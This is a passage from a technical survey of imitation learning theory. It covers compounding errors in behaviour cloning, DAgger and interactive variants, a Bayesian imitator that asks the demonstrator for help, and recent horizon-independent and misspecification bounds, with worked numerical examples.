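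Suppose a learner wrongly chooses $a_2$ in $s_0$ with probability $H\varepsilon$, copies the expert perfectly in $s_1$, and always chooses wrongly in $s_2$. On the expert's states it errs only at the first of the $H$ steps, so its average error is $\varepsilon$. When it acts for itself, it enters $s_2$ with probability $H\varepsilon$, in which case it gets all $H$ steps wrong. With $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it makes 100 mistakes in one episode out of ten, an average of 10 per episode. More demonstrations could make the first mistake rarer, but they would never show the learner what to do in $s_2$.

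Ross and colleagues quote an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which the errors are spread over the steps. A program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using the previous item as input. It errs with probability $\varepsilon$ when that input is correct, but at test time its input is its own previous prediction. For the same $H$ and $\varepsilon$, it can make about 4.7 mistakes on average.

### The number of mistakes and the cost of each

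A uniform error of 0.001 would limit the learner's chance of a mistake to 0.001 in every state, including $s_2$. It could then make at most $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$ mistakes per episode on average, wherever it went. This is about 50 times fewer than the average condition allows when the error is the same at every step. (If the learner does not randomise either, a uniform error below 1 means that it agrees with the expert everywhere.)

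In the three-state task, each mistake adds only 1 to the regret. If the expert took over in $s_2$, nothing more would go wrong, so the regret is large only because the learner makes many mistakes. On a cliff road, by contrast, a single mistake ends the drive and forfeits all the remaining reward. A learner with a uniform error of 0.001 still makes at most 0.1 mistakes per 100-step drive on average, but each loses about 50 steps' worth of reward, so the regret can be about 5. The following table gives the worst case over 100 steps when the error on the expert's states is the same at every step.

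| | Average error of 0.001 on the expert's states | Error of at most 0.001 in every state |
|---|---|---|
| Expected mistakes | about 5 | 0.1 |
| Regret if each mistake costs 1 | about 5 | 0.1 |
| Regret if the first mistake forfeits all remaining reward | about 5 | about 5 |

Uniform accuracy therefore removes the quadratic growth only when mistakes are cheap to repair.

### The performance difference lemma

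The performance difference lemma separates the two effects exactly. Let $V^*_t(s)$ be the expected reward from step $t$ onwards if the expert acts from state $s$. Let $Q^*_t(s,a)$ be the same quantity if the learner first takes action $a$ and the expert acts from the next step on. The lemma states that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^H \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_t^{\hat\pi},\; a \sim \hat\pi}\big[V^*_t(s) - Q^*_t(s,a)\big],$$

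where $d_t^{\hat\pi}$ is the distribution of states at step $t$ when the learner drives.

The proof uses a series of drives shared by the learner and the expert. In drive $t$ the learner controls the first $t$ steps and the expert controls the rest, so drive 0 is entirely the expert's and drive $H$ is entirely the learner's. The regret is therefore the sum of the differences in expected reward between each drive and the next. Drives $t-1$ and $t$ differ only in who chooses the action at step $t$, because the learner controls both drives before that step and the expert controls both after it. The difference in their expected reward is the $t$-th term of the sum.

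When the learner picks the expert's action, the term in brackets is zero. The regret therefore equals the expected number of mistakes in the learner's own states, multiplied by the average cost of a mistake when the expert takes over straight afterwards. The recoverability constant is the largest possible cost of this kind:

$$\mu = \max_{t,s,a}\,\big[V^*_t(s) - Q^*_t(s,a)\big].$$

If $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ is the learner's average error on its own states, the regret is at most $\mu H \varepsilon_{\text{own}}$. In the three-state task $\mu = 1$, on the cliff road $\mu$ can be as large as $H$, and many tasks lie in between. If the effect of a wrong action fades by 10% at every step, $\mu$ is of order 10 however long the episode lasts. In Super Tux Kart, a kart that falls off the track is put back in the middle of it, so even a fall adds fairly little regret.

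Because $\mu$ is a maximum over all states and actions, it is a uniform condition, but on the task and the expert rather than on the learner's accuracy. It is hard to estimate from demonstrations, which seldom show the expert recovering from trouble that only a learner gets into. Ross and Bagnell did not need $\mu$ for their bound because they assumed that every mistake had the maximum possible cost. Ross and colleagues take the maximum only over states that the learner can reach, and the lemma involves only the average cost of the mistakes the learner makes. An evaluator could estimate this average by handing control to the expert after a sample of mistakes, though a sample can miss rare mistakes with a high cost.

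### DAgger

The remaining task is to make $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ small. Ross and Bagnell had proposed training a separate policy for each step, in order, on the states that the earlier policies reach. This requires $H$ policies, which is impractical for long tasks. Ross and colleagues replaced it with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which trains a single policy in rounds:

1. Record the expert and fit a first policy to the recordings, as in behaviour cloning.
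2. Let the current policy act, and save the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and fit a new policy to the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The guarantee comes from online learning, in which a learner commits to a policy in each round and only then finds out that round's loss function. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. (This regret is a different quantity from the $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$ used so far.) For round $i$, Ross and colleagues define the loss $\ell_i(\pi)$ of any policy $\pi$ as its average error on the states that the current policy $\pi_i$ reaches. The no-regret property then gives

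$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi_i) \le \underbrace{\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi)}_{\varepsilon_N} + \gamma_N, \qquad \gamma_N \to 0.$$

Here $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ is the error of policy $\pi_i$ on its own states, which is the quantity the lemma requires. If these errors average at most $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$ over $N$ rounds, at least one policy has an error that small, and its regret against the expert is at most $\mu H(\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N)$. With $H = 100$, $\mu = 1$ and $\varepsilon_N = 0.001$, the $\varepsilon_N$ term adds 0.1 to this bound. For losses with enough curvature, $\gamma_N$ shrinks roughly as $1/N$, so about $\mu H$ rounds are enough to reduce the $\gamma_N$ term to a constant.

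DAgger needs only a small average error because it measures that average on the states where the policy will act. But $\varepsilon_N$ is small only if one policy in the class agrees with the expert across all the states that the successive learners reached, including the poor early ones. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robotics, describes the bounds as depending on the loss achievable at the visited states. The bounds also assume the no-regret property, which is reasonable for the linear models that Ross and colleagues trained, but no general theorem establishes it for deep networks.

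In Super Tux Kart, behaviour cloning did not improve with more data because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and never showed how to recover. Ross and Bagnell's earlier method, SMILe, fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 rounds, while DAgger's policy never fell off after 15 rounds. Ross and colleagues also trained players for Super Mario Bros., where the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get unstuck. The DAgger players reached such spots in training and learned to escape. The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where the program's guess for one letter was only a small part of its input for the next. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%.

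### What DAgger requires of the expert

Twenty rounds of kart racing, at about 1,000 images each, require about 20,000 labels. The Mario experiments used 5,000 labels per round, but their expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. A human expert has to indicate how they would steer while the car does something else, and the early policies could be dangerous to run in a real car.

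Ross and colleagues let the expert take control at random on a fraction $\beta$ of the steps in the early rounds, so the data no longer come from the states the learner would reach on its own. Over $H$ steps, they bound the sum of the absolute differences between the shared-control and learner-only state distributions by $2H\beta$, but this sum can never exceed 2. With 100 steps, the bound is therefore uninformative if the expert controls even 1% of them, and $\beta$ must fall towards zero for the guarantee to hold. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) also notes that, in practice, constant switching makes the system oscillate, so experts find it hard to give useful corrections.

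Several variants of DAgger require fewer expert labels. In HG-DAgger, the expert watches and takes over only when the policy gets into trouble. According to *Physical AI*, ThriftyDAgger requests help in states that are novel or risky. It measures novelty by the disagreement among several trained policies, and risk by the estimated chance of completing the task. *TubeDAgger* (2025) decides when to request help using reachability analysis, which computes where the system could go from its current state. A method that requests labels selectively will miss one it needs if it misjudges a state as safe.

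Expert labels do not always reduce the data required. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, for some tasks with $|S|$ states, any learner has regret of order $|S|H^2/N$ after $N$ episodes, even if the expert labels every state the learner visits. With 100 states and 100 steps, reducing the regret to 1 takes on the order of a million episodes. This is compatible with DAgger's bound, since $\mu$ can be as large as $H$.

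Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, found a more general advantage for interaction by counting labelled states instead of whole episodes. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the latest policy, has the expert label one randomly chosen state from the run, and updates the policy at once. Suppose the expert does not randomise and belongs to a class of $B$ policies, and no episode yields a total reward above $R$. After $n$ labels, STAGGER's regret is of order $\mu H \log B / n$. The same number of labels in recorded episodes gives a bound of order $R H \log B / n$ for log-loss cloning, a form of behaviour cloning with a better guarantee than the one proved above. If $R = 100$ and $\mu = 1$, STAGGER has the better guarantee for the same budget if an interactive label costs less than about 100 times as much as a recorded one.

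Li and Zhang tested this on four simulated robot tasks of 1,000 steps, with trained neural networks as the experts. With half as many labels, STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several tasks, though its advantage was smaller on the easier ones. A hybrid version, WARM-STAGGER, first discards every policy that contradicts the recorded demonstrations, then asks the expert about states the remaining policies reach. Its guarantee is not much worse than the better of the guarantees for using only demonstrations or only questions, and Li and Zhang construct a task in which it needs far fewer labels than either source alone.

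Brantley and colleagues' method needs no further expert labels, but the learner must still practise in the environment. They train several policies on the same demonstrations and use reinforcement learning to steer the learner away from states where those policies disagree. If training comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable loss, the regret is at most $3\mu\kappa\varepsilon H$. Each way of splitting the states into a familiar set and the rest gives a value, which is the largest density ratio that any policy in the class can produce inside the familiar set, divided by the smallest variance among the trained policies outside it. The constant $\kappa$ is the smallest of these values.

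In the three-state task, $s_0$ and $s_1$ are familiar, with a density ratio of at most 1. There is no data about $s_2$, so the trained policies' probabilities there are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, with a variance of about $1/12$. This makes $\kappa$ about 12, and with $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the bound is 3.6 instead of 10. In simulations of this task with up to 500 steps, the regret stayed nearly constant, while cloning sometimes did very badly. But a small $\kappa$ requires another uniform condition, that the policies disagree in every unfamiliar state. Networks trained on the same demonstrations may well agree on the wrong action in some of them.

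### An imitator that asks when plausible models disagree

The methods above learn from repeated episodes. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) consider an imitator that acts in a single history with no restarts. At any step, the imitator can ask the demonstrator to choose the action.

The imitator starts with a finite or countable list of models of the demonstrator, each with a positive prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then ranks the models by weight and keeps a model only if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the probability left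 over.

Suppose two models remain. One gives braking a probability of 0.7 and swerving 0.3, while the other gives each 0.5. The imitator brakes with probability 0.5, swerves with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2. If one model gave braking a probability of 1 and the other gave swerving a probability of 1, the imitator would always ask.

This rule limits the density ratio at every step. Let $\pi^d$ be the true demonstrator and $\theta$ the probability of asking. As long as $\pi^d$ is among the remaining models, the imitator chooses action $a$ unaided with probability at most $\pi^d(a)$, and the demonstrator chooses it on request with probability $\theta\,\pi^d(a)$. The total is at most $(1+\theta)\,\pi^d(a)$. An action that the demonstrator would never take therefore has probability zero, even in a situation that has never come up before. A quantilizer also limits this ratio,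 but its limit of $1/q$ stays the same at every step, whereas $\theta$ tends to fall as the imitator learns. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of $\theta^3$ over all time is at most

$$s = |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $w$ is the prior weight of the true demonstrator.

Their main theorem concerns any bad event in the first $t$ steps that would have probability $p$ if the demonstrator acted throughout. It also assumes that the consequences of an action do not depend on who chose it. For very small $p$, the probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true demonstrator stays among the remaining models is at most about

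$$\frac{t^2 s}{(\log(1/p))^3}.$$

The bound must also include the probability that the true demonstrator ever drops out, which is at most $\alpha/w$. It assumes no limit on how bad the event is. Cohen and colleagues argue that this matters because a rise in probability from one in a billion to 1% is far more worrying than a rise from 1% to 2%.

As the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator, the first part of the bound goes to zero, but extremely slowly. With two actions, 100 steps, $w = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the theorem gives a limit below 1 only for events with a probability under about $10^{-7400}$. The guarantee is more useful for things the demonstrator would never do, because the first part is then zero and the total probability is at most $\alpha/w$. A smaller $\alpha$ lowers this limit but keeps more models under consideration, which leads to more questions.

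In a simulation, the imitator did much better than the worst-case bounds. It replaced a travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients, each of whom quits if the choices stop matching their tastes. The list contained about half a million models, and $\alpha$ was $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of about 12,000 requests each, the imitator asked for help an average of about 490 times per run, and no client quit. Assuming all the models started with equal weight, the bound $s$ for this example is around $10^{50}$.

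All these guarantees require the true demonstrator to be on the list and $\alpha$ to be smaller than its prior weight. A list of all computer programs, weighted by length, would include any demonstrator that a program can reproduce exactly. But a demonstrator whose shortest program has 1,000 bits would have a weight of around $2^{-1000}$, and $\alpha$ would have to be smaller still. Cohen and colleagues offer no general way to estimate the weight, and acknowledge that a computational model of a real demonstrator will always be somewhat wrong. If the true demonstrator is not on the list, every remaining model may assign a high probability to an action the person would never take, and the imitator may then take it without asking.

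## Can learning from recorded demonstrations alone avoid that growth?

The quadratic bound starts from the learner's average error per step, and its factors of $H$ come from turning that average into regret. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, measured the error over whole trajectories instead, a trajectory being the full sequence of states and actions in one episode. They proved that behaviour cloning with a suitable loss can achieve a regret of order

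$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

without any further help from the expert. Here $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class that the learner searches, and $R$ is the largest total reward an episode can yield. The horizon has no separate factor. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, $R$ can be as large as $H$, so the bound grows linearly with the length of the episode. If the only reward is a pass or fail at the end, as for a mathematical proof, $R$ is 1 and the length drops out.

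### One error per trajectory

Suppose the expert is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{traj}}$ be the probability that the learner would have chosen a different action from the expert on at least one step of an episode in which the expert acts. This probability averages over trajectories but takes the worst case over the steps within each one, because an episode with one disagreement counts as much as an episode with fifty.

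The probability is the same when the learner drives, because the two drives pass through the same states until the first departure. A departure costs at most $R$, and so

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le R\,\varepsilon_{\text{traj}}.$$

If we know only the average error per step, $\varepsilon$, the best bound we can give is $\varepsilon_{\text{traj}} \le H\varepsilon$. The regret bound is then $RH\varepsilon$, which is the quadratic bound when $R = H$.

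Foster and colleagues avoid the extra $H$ by bounding $\varepsilon_{\text{traj}}$ directly from the data. The argument is simplest when every policy in the class is deterministic, one of them is the expert's, and the learner picks a policy that matches every recorded action. A policy that departs from the expert in a fraction $x$ of trajectories matches $n$ independent recordings with probability $(1-x)^n \le e^{-nx}$. Adding up this probability over all the policies in the class shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's choice satisfies

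$$\varepsilon_{\text{traj}} \le \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The older analysis applied a bound of this size to the per-step error $\varepsilon$ and then multiplied by $H$. Both parts of this calculation can be tight, but not for the same learner. $\varepsilon$ can be as large as $\varepsilon_{\text{traj}}$ only if the learner errs throughout every trajectory in which it errs at all. Multiplying by $H$ is necessary only if the learner errs about once per trajectory, and then $\varepsilon$ is $H$ times smaller than $\varepsilon_{\text{traj}}$.

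*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* notes that cloning has no regret on Ross and Bagnell's three-state task after a single recorded episode, because that episode shows the right action in both states the expert visits. Cloning would therefore not return the policy whose regret is $H^2\varepsilon$.

For a numerical comparison, take $H = 100$, a class of a million policies, 10,000 recorded trajectories and $\delta = 0.05$. Then $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$ is about 16.8, and the two analyses give these bounds on regret:

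| Largest total reward | Error per step, multiplied by $H$ | Error per trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| $R = 100$ | 16.8 | 0.17 |
| $R = 1$ | 0.17 | 0.0017 |

With $R = 100$, guaranteeing a regret of at most 1 takes about 168,000 recordings by the older analysis and 1,700 by the newer one.

A million policies is a very small class, however. A network with a million 32-bit parameters can represent up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ policies, which makes $\log|\Pi|$ about 22 million, so the bound is uninformative until there are more than 22 million recordings. Finer measures of complexity can replace the count. For example, Foster and colleagues show that $\log|\Pi|$ can be replaced by a quantity of order $d$ for policies that depend linearly on $d$ features. For deep networks, the theorem is better evidence of how regret scales with the horizon than of how large the regret is.

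### Logarithmic loss and Hellinger distance

A learner cannot match every recorded action if its policies randomise. The main theorem therefore concerns a learner that minimises the logarithmic loss,

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \sum_{h=1}^H \log\frac{1}{\pi(a_h^i \mid s_h^i)},$$

where $s_h^i$ and $a_h^i$ are the state and action at step $h$ of recording $i$. Developers already use this loss to train language models to predict the next token. Its sum over a trajectory has a useful interpretation. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and the transition probabilities are the same for every policy. Minimising the logarithmic loss therefore selects the policy under which the recorded trajectories are most likely, even though the learner does not know how the environment works.

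Let $P^\pi$ be the distribution of trajectories when policy $\pi$ acts. The squared Hellinger distance between two such distributions is

$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_\tau \left(\sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2.$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. (Some papers include a factor of one half.) Standard results on maximum likelihood show that if the class contains the expert, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

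$$D_H^2(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^*}) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The KL divergence from the expert to the learner would be less convenient here, because it is infinite whenever the learner assigns zero probability to a trajectory that the expert produces, however rarely.

To get from this distance to regret, let $p(\tau)$ be the probability that the learner would choose every one of the expert's actions along an expert trajectory $\tau$. For a deterministic expert, $\varepsilon_{\text{traj}}$ is the average of $1-p$, and $D_H^2$ is the average of $2(1-\sqrt p)$. Since $1-p = (1-\sqrt p)(1+\sqrt p)$ is at most $2(1-\sqrt p)$, it follows that $\varepsilon_{\text{traj}} \le D_H^2$. Foster and colleagues use a looser constant and obtain

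$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 4R\,D_H^2(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}) \le \frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

In the example above with $R = 100$, this comes to 1.4.

If training is imperfect and the learner's total loss exceeds the minimum by $e$ per trajectory, the guarantee still holds, but the bound rises by an amount of order $Re$. This excess adds up over steps, so a learner whose loss is 0.001 above the minimum at every step has an excess of 0.1 over 100 steps and 1 over 1,000. With a fixed excess per step, the bound therefore includes a factor of $H$ again.

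### The price of weaker assumptions

The fast rate depends on three assumptions: the class contains the expert, the policies share parameters across steps, and the expert is deterministic. The table shows the order of the regret when the first assumption (realizability) holds and the other two vary. $\Pi_1$ is the set of rules available at a single step.

| Expert and policy class | Total reward at most $R$ | Reward between 0 and 1 at each step |
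|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, shared parameters | $R\log\lvert\Pi\rvert / n$ | $H\log\lvert\Pi\rvert / n$ |
| Deterministic, separate rule for each step | $HR\log\lvert\Pi_1\rvert / n$ | $H^2\log\lvert\Pi_1\rvert / n$ |
| Randomising, shared parameters | $R\sqrt{\log\lvert\Pi\rvert / n}$ | $H\sqrt{\log\lvert\Pi\rvert / n}$ |

If the learner chooses a separate rule for each step, the number of policies is $|\Pi_1|^H$, so $\log|\Pi| = H\log|\Pi_1|$ grows with $H$. Consider a task with 100 states and two actions. A policy that applies one rule throughout has $\log|\Pi| = 100\log 2 \approx 69$, and with $R = H = 100$, reaching a regret of 1 takes on the order of 7,000 recordings. With a separate rule for each of the 100 steps, it takes about 700,000. A transformer, the usual architecture of a language model, applies the same weights at every position, so it avoids this extra factor of $H$.

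The lower bound of order $|S|H^2/N$ in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* applies to policies with a separate rule for each step. In the task used to prove it, most states are rare, each with a probability of about $1/N$ at any step, where $N$ is the number of episodes. After $N$ episodes, about 37% of the rare states have not come up at a given step. Seeing such a state at step 3 doesn't help at step 7, because the right action may be different. A wrong guess leads to a state that yields no reward for the rest of the episode. Asking the expert during practice doesn't help either, since a learner that leaves the expert's path enters that same state and learns nothing more.

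If the learner knows the transition probabilities, it can do better. The same paper's MIMIC-MD algorithm copies the expert in states where the data include the expert's action. Elsewhere it chooses actions so that it visits states as often as the expert does in a held-out half of the recordings. Its regret is of order $|S|H^{3/2}/N$, which for 100 states and 100 steps reduces the number of episodes needed from about a million to about 100,000.

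With shared parameters, the theoretical case for consulting an expert interactively is weaker than it used to seem. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states and two candidate policies in which every method has a regret of order $H/n$ after $n$ episodes, even if it can question the expert and any mistake can be repaired with a loss of at most 1. This comparison counts episodes, so it does not contradict the advantage that Li and Zhang found by counting labelled states. Interaction can also help for other reasons. In another example from Foster and colleagues, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but the second action can correct any first move. A learner that has only recordings must learn the pattern, whereas DAgger only needs to learn the correction.

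**A deterministic expert.** When the expert is deterministic, one contradictory action is enough to rule out a policy. When the expert randomises, the learner has to estimate frequencies, and reducing the error of an estimated frequency tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. Foster and colleagues' bound becomes, up to constants and logarithms of $n$,

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \log|\Pi|}{n}} + \frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

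where $\sigma^2$ is the part of the variance in total reward that comes from the expert's own random choices. It is at most $R^2$, and 0 for a deterministic expert. With $R = H = 100$, a million policies and 10,000 recordings, the first term can be about 3.7, compared with 0.14 for the second. If no single action changes the expected reward by more than 1, $\sigma^2$ is at most $H$ and the first term falls to 0.37. Interaction cannot remove the slow term in general, since the matching lower bound also holds for learners that can question the expert.

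*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* nevertheless proves a fast rate for randomising experts in tasks with few states. The guarantee is for expected regret, which averages over datasets, so those that happen to make the learner better than the expert offset those that make it worse. But Foster and colleagues show that in any one run the regret is at least of order $\sigma/\sqrt n$ with probability at least one in eight.

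The demonstrations may also be a corrupted version of the behaviour the learner should match. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study an expert whose action at each step is replaced by noise with probability $\eta$. The number of recordings needed to compete with the clean expert grows exponentially with $H$, roughly as $(1-\eta)^{-H}$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $H = 100$, only about one recording in 38,000 contains no noise. After a corrupted step, the recording may show states that the clean expert would never reach. If the learner can instead ask the noisy expert about states from the learner's own episodes, the number of episodes needed grows only polynomially with $H$.

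Sriraman and colleagues propose this as a reason why on-policy distillation often beats training on the teacher's own text. In on-policy distillation, a student language model writes text and a teacher model grades it token by token. They tested their version on sums of 31 numbers modulo 7 and on school mathematics problems. It was competitive with cloning when the teacher was reliable, and far better when the teacher was noisy.

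### Experiments with longer episodes

Foster and colleagues tested whether regret depends on episode length in Walker2d, a physics simulation in which a two-legged figure learns to walk, and BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player shoots at approaching enemies. They trained networks to imitate experts with the same architecture, which ensured realizability, and made the experts deterministic by having them always take the central or most likely action. Episodes ranged from 50 to 500 steps, with rewards rescaled so that the expert's average total did not grow with episode length. Regret in Walker2d was largely independent of episode length. In BeamRider it fell slightly as episodes got longer, perhaps because each recording then contains more examples.

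In the language task, a small transformer had to complete strings of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order, with a reward of 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. Here, by contrast, regret rose with the length of the string when the number of recordings was fixed. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings being harder to complete and requiring a richer class of policies. As evidence, they show that a measure based on the size of the expert network's weights also rose with length. The explanation is plausible, but the measure is only a proxy for the complexity term in the theorem. The explanation also implies that sharing parameters does not guarantee a regret independent of length if longer tasks require more complicated behaviour.

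Foster and colleagues trained a Walker2d policy with logarithmic loss and found that both the Hellinger distance and the loss on held-out recordings closely tracked the policy's reward. When they trained with squared error instead, some policies had nearly the same held-out loss but quite different rewards. The Hellinger distance still predicted performance well.

### Experts outside the class

In practice the learner may be unable to represent the expert's policy. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from people, who can recognise hand gestures at intersections that the car's sensors may miss. A small language model that imitates a large one has a similar limitation.

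Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, asked how far the learned policy can then fall behind the best policy in the class. They look for guarantees of the form

$$D_H^2(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}) \le C_{\text{apx}}\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_H^2(P^\pi,P^{\pi^*}) + \text{a term that vanishes as } n \text{ grows}.$$

If $C_{\text{apx}}$ were constant, errors would not grow with the horizon $H$. With logarithmic loss, however, $C_{\text{apx}}$ can be of order $H$ or worse, even with unlimited data.

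Suppose an expert gives one fixed 100-token reply to each prompt, and the class contains two models. Model A copies the expert perfectly on 99% of prompts, but on the remaining 1% it assigns each correct token a probability of 0.1. Model B assigns each correct token a probability of 0.98 on every prompt.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average logarithmic loss per reply | 2.30 | 2.02 |
| Probability of departing from the expert's reply | 0.01 | 0.87 |
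| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.02 | 1.27 |

Training on logarithmic loss selects B, although A is much closer to the expert. The loss grows without limit as the probability of a correct reply approaches zero, so A's 1% of failures outweigh B's small errors everywhere else. The Hellinger distance caps how much each failure counts.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that the $\rho$-estimator, a method from statistics, achieves a constant $C_{\text{apx}}$. It compares policies in pairs, scoring the ratio of the probabilities they assign to each whole trajectory with a function bounded between −1 and 1. In the example, A scores higher on 99% of prompts, and the bound limits its loss to one point on each of the others. The method resembles the pairwise comparisons that Amortila and colleagues used to stop regression from amplifying errors. But it requires solving a minimax problem over all pairs of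 policies, which makes it impractical for large networks.

More practical changes to the logarithmic loss reduce $C_{\text{apx}}$ only partly. If the expert's own probabilities are available, as when one language model imitates another, mixing them into the loss and validating on held-out trajectories brings $C_{\text{apx}}$ down to order $H$, up to logarithmic factors. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method that adds up separate losses for each token can improve on order $H$ in general, a limit they call the next-token prediction barrier. Their proof uses a task in which the best policy in the class is at a squared distance of only $2^{-H}$ from the expert. For $H = 100$ this is about $10^{-30}$, so multiplying it by 100 would make no practical difference. The example with two models shows that the ordinary logarithmic loss can amplify error even when the distance is not this small.

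They also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm of any kind achieves a factor substantially below a power of $H$ for a simple class of models that are linear in known features. When there are only two possible tokens, an algorithm can use more computing time to reduce the factor to about $H/K$ for any constant $K$.

Another approach is to let the learner practise in the environment. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues do this with inverse reinforcement learning, which alternates between finding a reward that separates the expert's behaviour from the learner's and training the learner to increase that reward. However, they cite a lower bound by Jia and colleagues showing that, even with this practice, a learner may need a number of interactions exponential in $H$ without further assumptions, even if the expert reports the long-term value of any action.

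The additional assumption is reward-agnostic policy completeness. For any policy in the class and any reward the learner might face, each of the expert's states has an action that improves most on that policy. The completeness error $\varepsilon_\Pi$ is the gap between this improvement and the best the class can achieve, averaged over the expert's states and then maximised over policies and rewards. The condition is therefore average over states but uniform over policies and rewards. The learner need not copy the expert's actions if it can find others that are nearly as good.

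With unlimited demonstrations, GUITAR, an algorithm from Espinosa-Dice and colleagues, has a regret of at most $H\varepsilon_\Pi$ plus terms that more practice can reduce. The regret is linear in $H$ if $\varepsilon_\Pi$ stays constant, but $\varepsilon_\Pi$ can be as large as $H$. GUITAR needs less practice because it starts the learner in recorded states instead of at the beginning of the task. However, the learner may be unable to reach some of the expert's states. In a simulated maze, for example, a barrier blocked a four-legged robot from following the expert. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues got better results by adding starting states from a less skilled policy that the learner could follow. The benefit depends on a density ratio between the best policy in the class and this extra data, which is the uniform coverage condition again.

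### A small class of rewards

Even with a perfectly expressive model, the class might have to be huge to include the expert. A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method or wording, and a model of how a particular person chooses among them is far more complicated than a test of correctness. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that the true reward belongs to a small class $\mathcal R$, and makes no assumption about how the demonstrator picks an answer. It treats a whole response as one action, so the horizon is 1.

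Maximum likelihood can fail in this setting. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers and there are two candidate rewards. The true reward marks 11 answers as correct, the other marks 10, and only one answer is correct under both. The demonstrator always gives that answer. If the learner models each reward by a policy that chooses evenly among its correct answers, each example has probability $1/10$ under the wrong reward and $1/11$ under the true one. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the wrong reward however many examples there are, and the resulting policy is correct 10% of the time.

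Joshi and colleagues propose an algorithm that gives every candidate reward an equal weight at the start. For each question, it works as follows:

1. Give the answer with the greatest total weight among the rewards that accept it.
2. Look at the demonstrator's answer, and discard every reward that rejects it.
3. Among the remaining rewards, double the weight of those that reject the learner's own answer.

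If the demonstrator is always correct, the learner makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal R|$ mistakes, whatever the order of the questions, even though it never finds out whether its own answers were correct. The learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrator's, so the weight lost in step 2 is at least the weight gained in step 3, and the total weight never increases. The true reward is never discarded, and its weight doubles with every mistake, so after $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which cannot exceed the initial total of $|\mathcal R|$. With a million candidate rewards, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes.

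For questions drawn independently from one distribution, Joshi and colleagues turn this into a bound on the error rate for new questions, of order $\log|\mathcal R|/m$ after $m$ demonstrations. With a million rewards, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 2.7%. If the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, the bound shrinks more slowly, with its rate moving towards $1/\sqrt m$. The algorithm has to store and update a weight for every candidate reward, which is impossible for a class of neural networks, and they leave a practical version for language models as an open problem.

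Adversarial imitation learning, which includes GUITAR, also relies on a class of rewards, and works over many steps because the learner can practise. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) reduces the number of demonstrations needed for a regret of $\epsilon$ to order $\sigma^2\log|\mathcal R|/\epsilon^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is now the variance of the expert's total reward. It also proves that no amount of practice removes the factor of $\sigma^2/\epsilon^2$. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) obtains a faster rate of order $1/N + 1/K$ for $N$ demonstrations and $K$ practice episodes, even when the expert randomises. This bound applies to an objective that includes penalties on the policy and the reward, so it does not contradict the slower limit for ordinary regret.

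## What changes when the actions are continuous, as in robotics?

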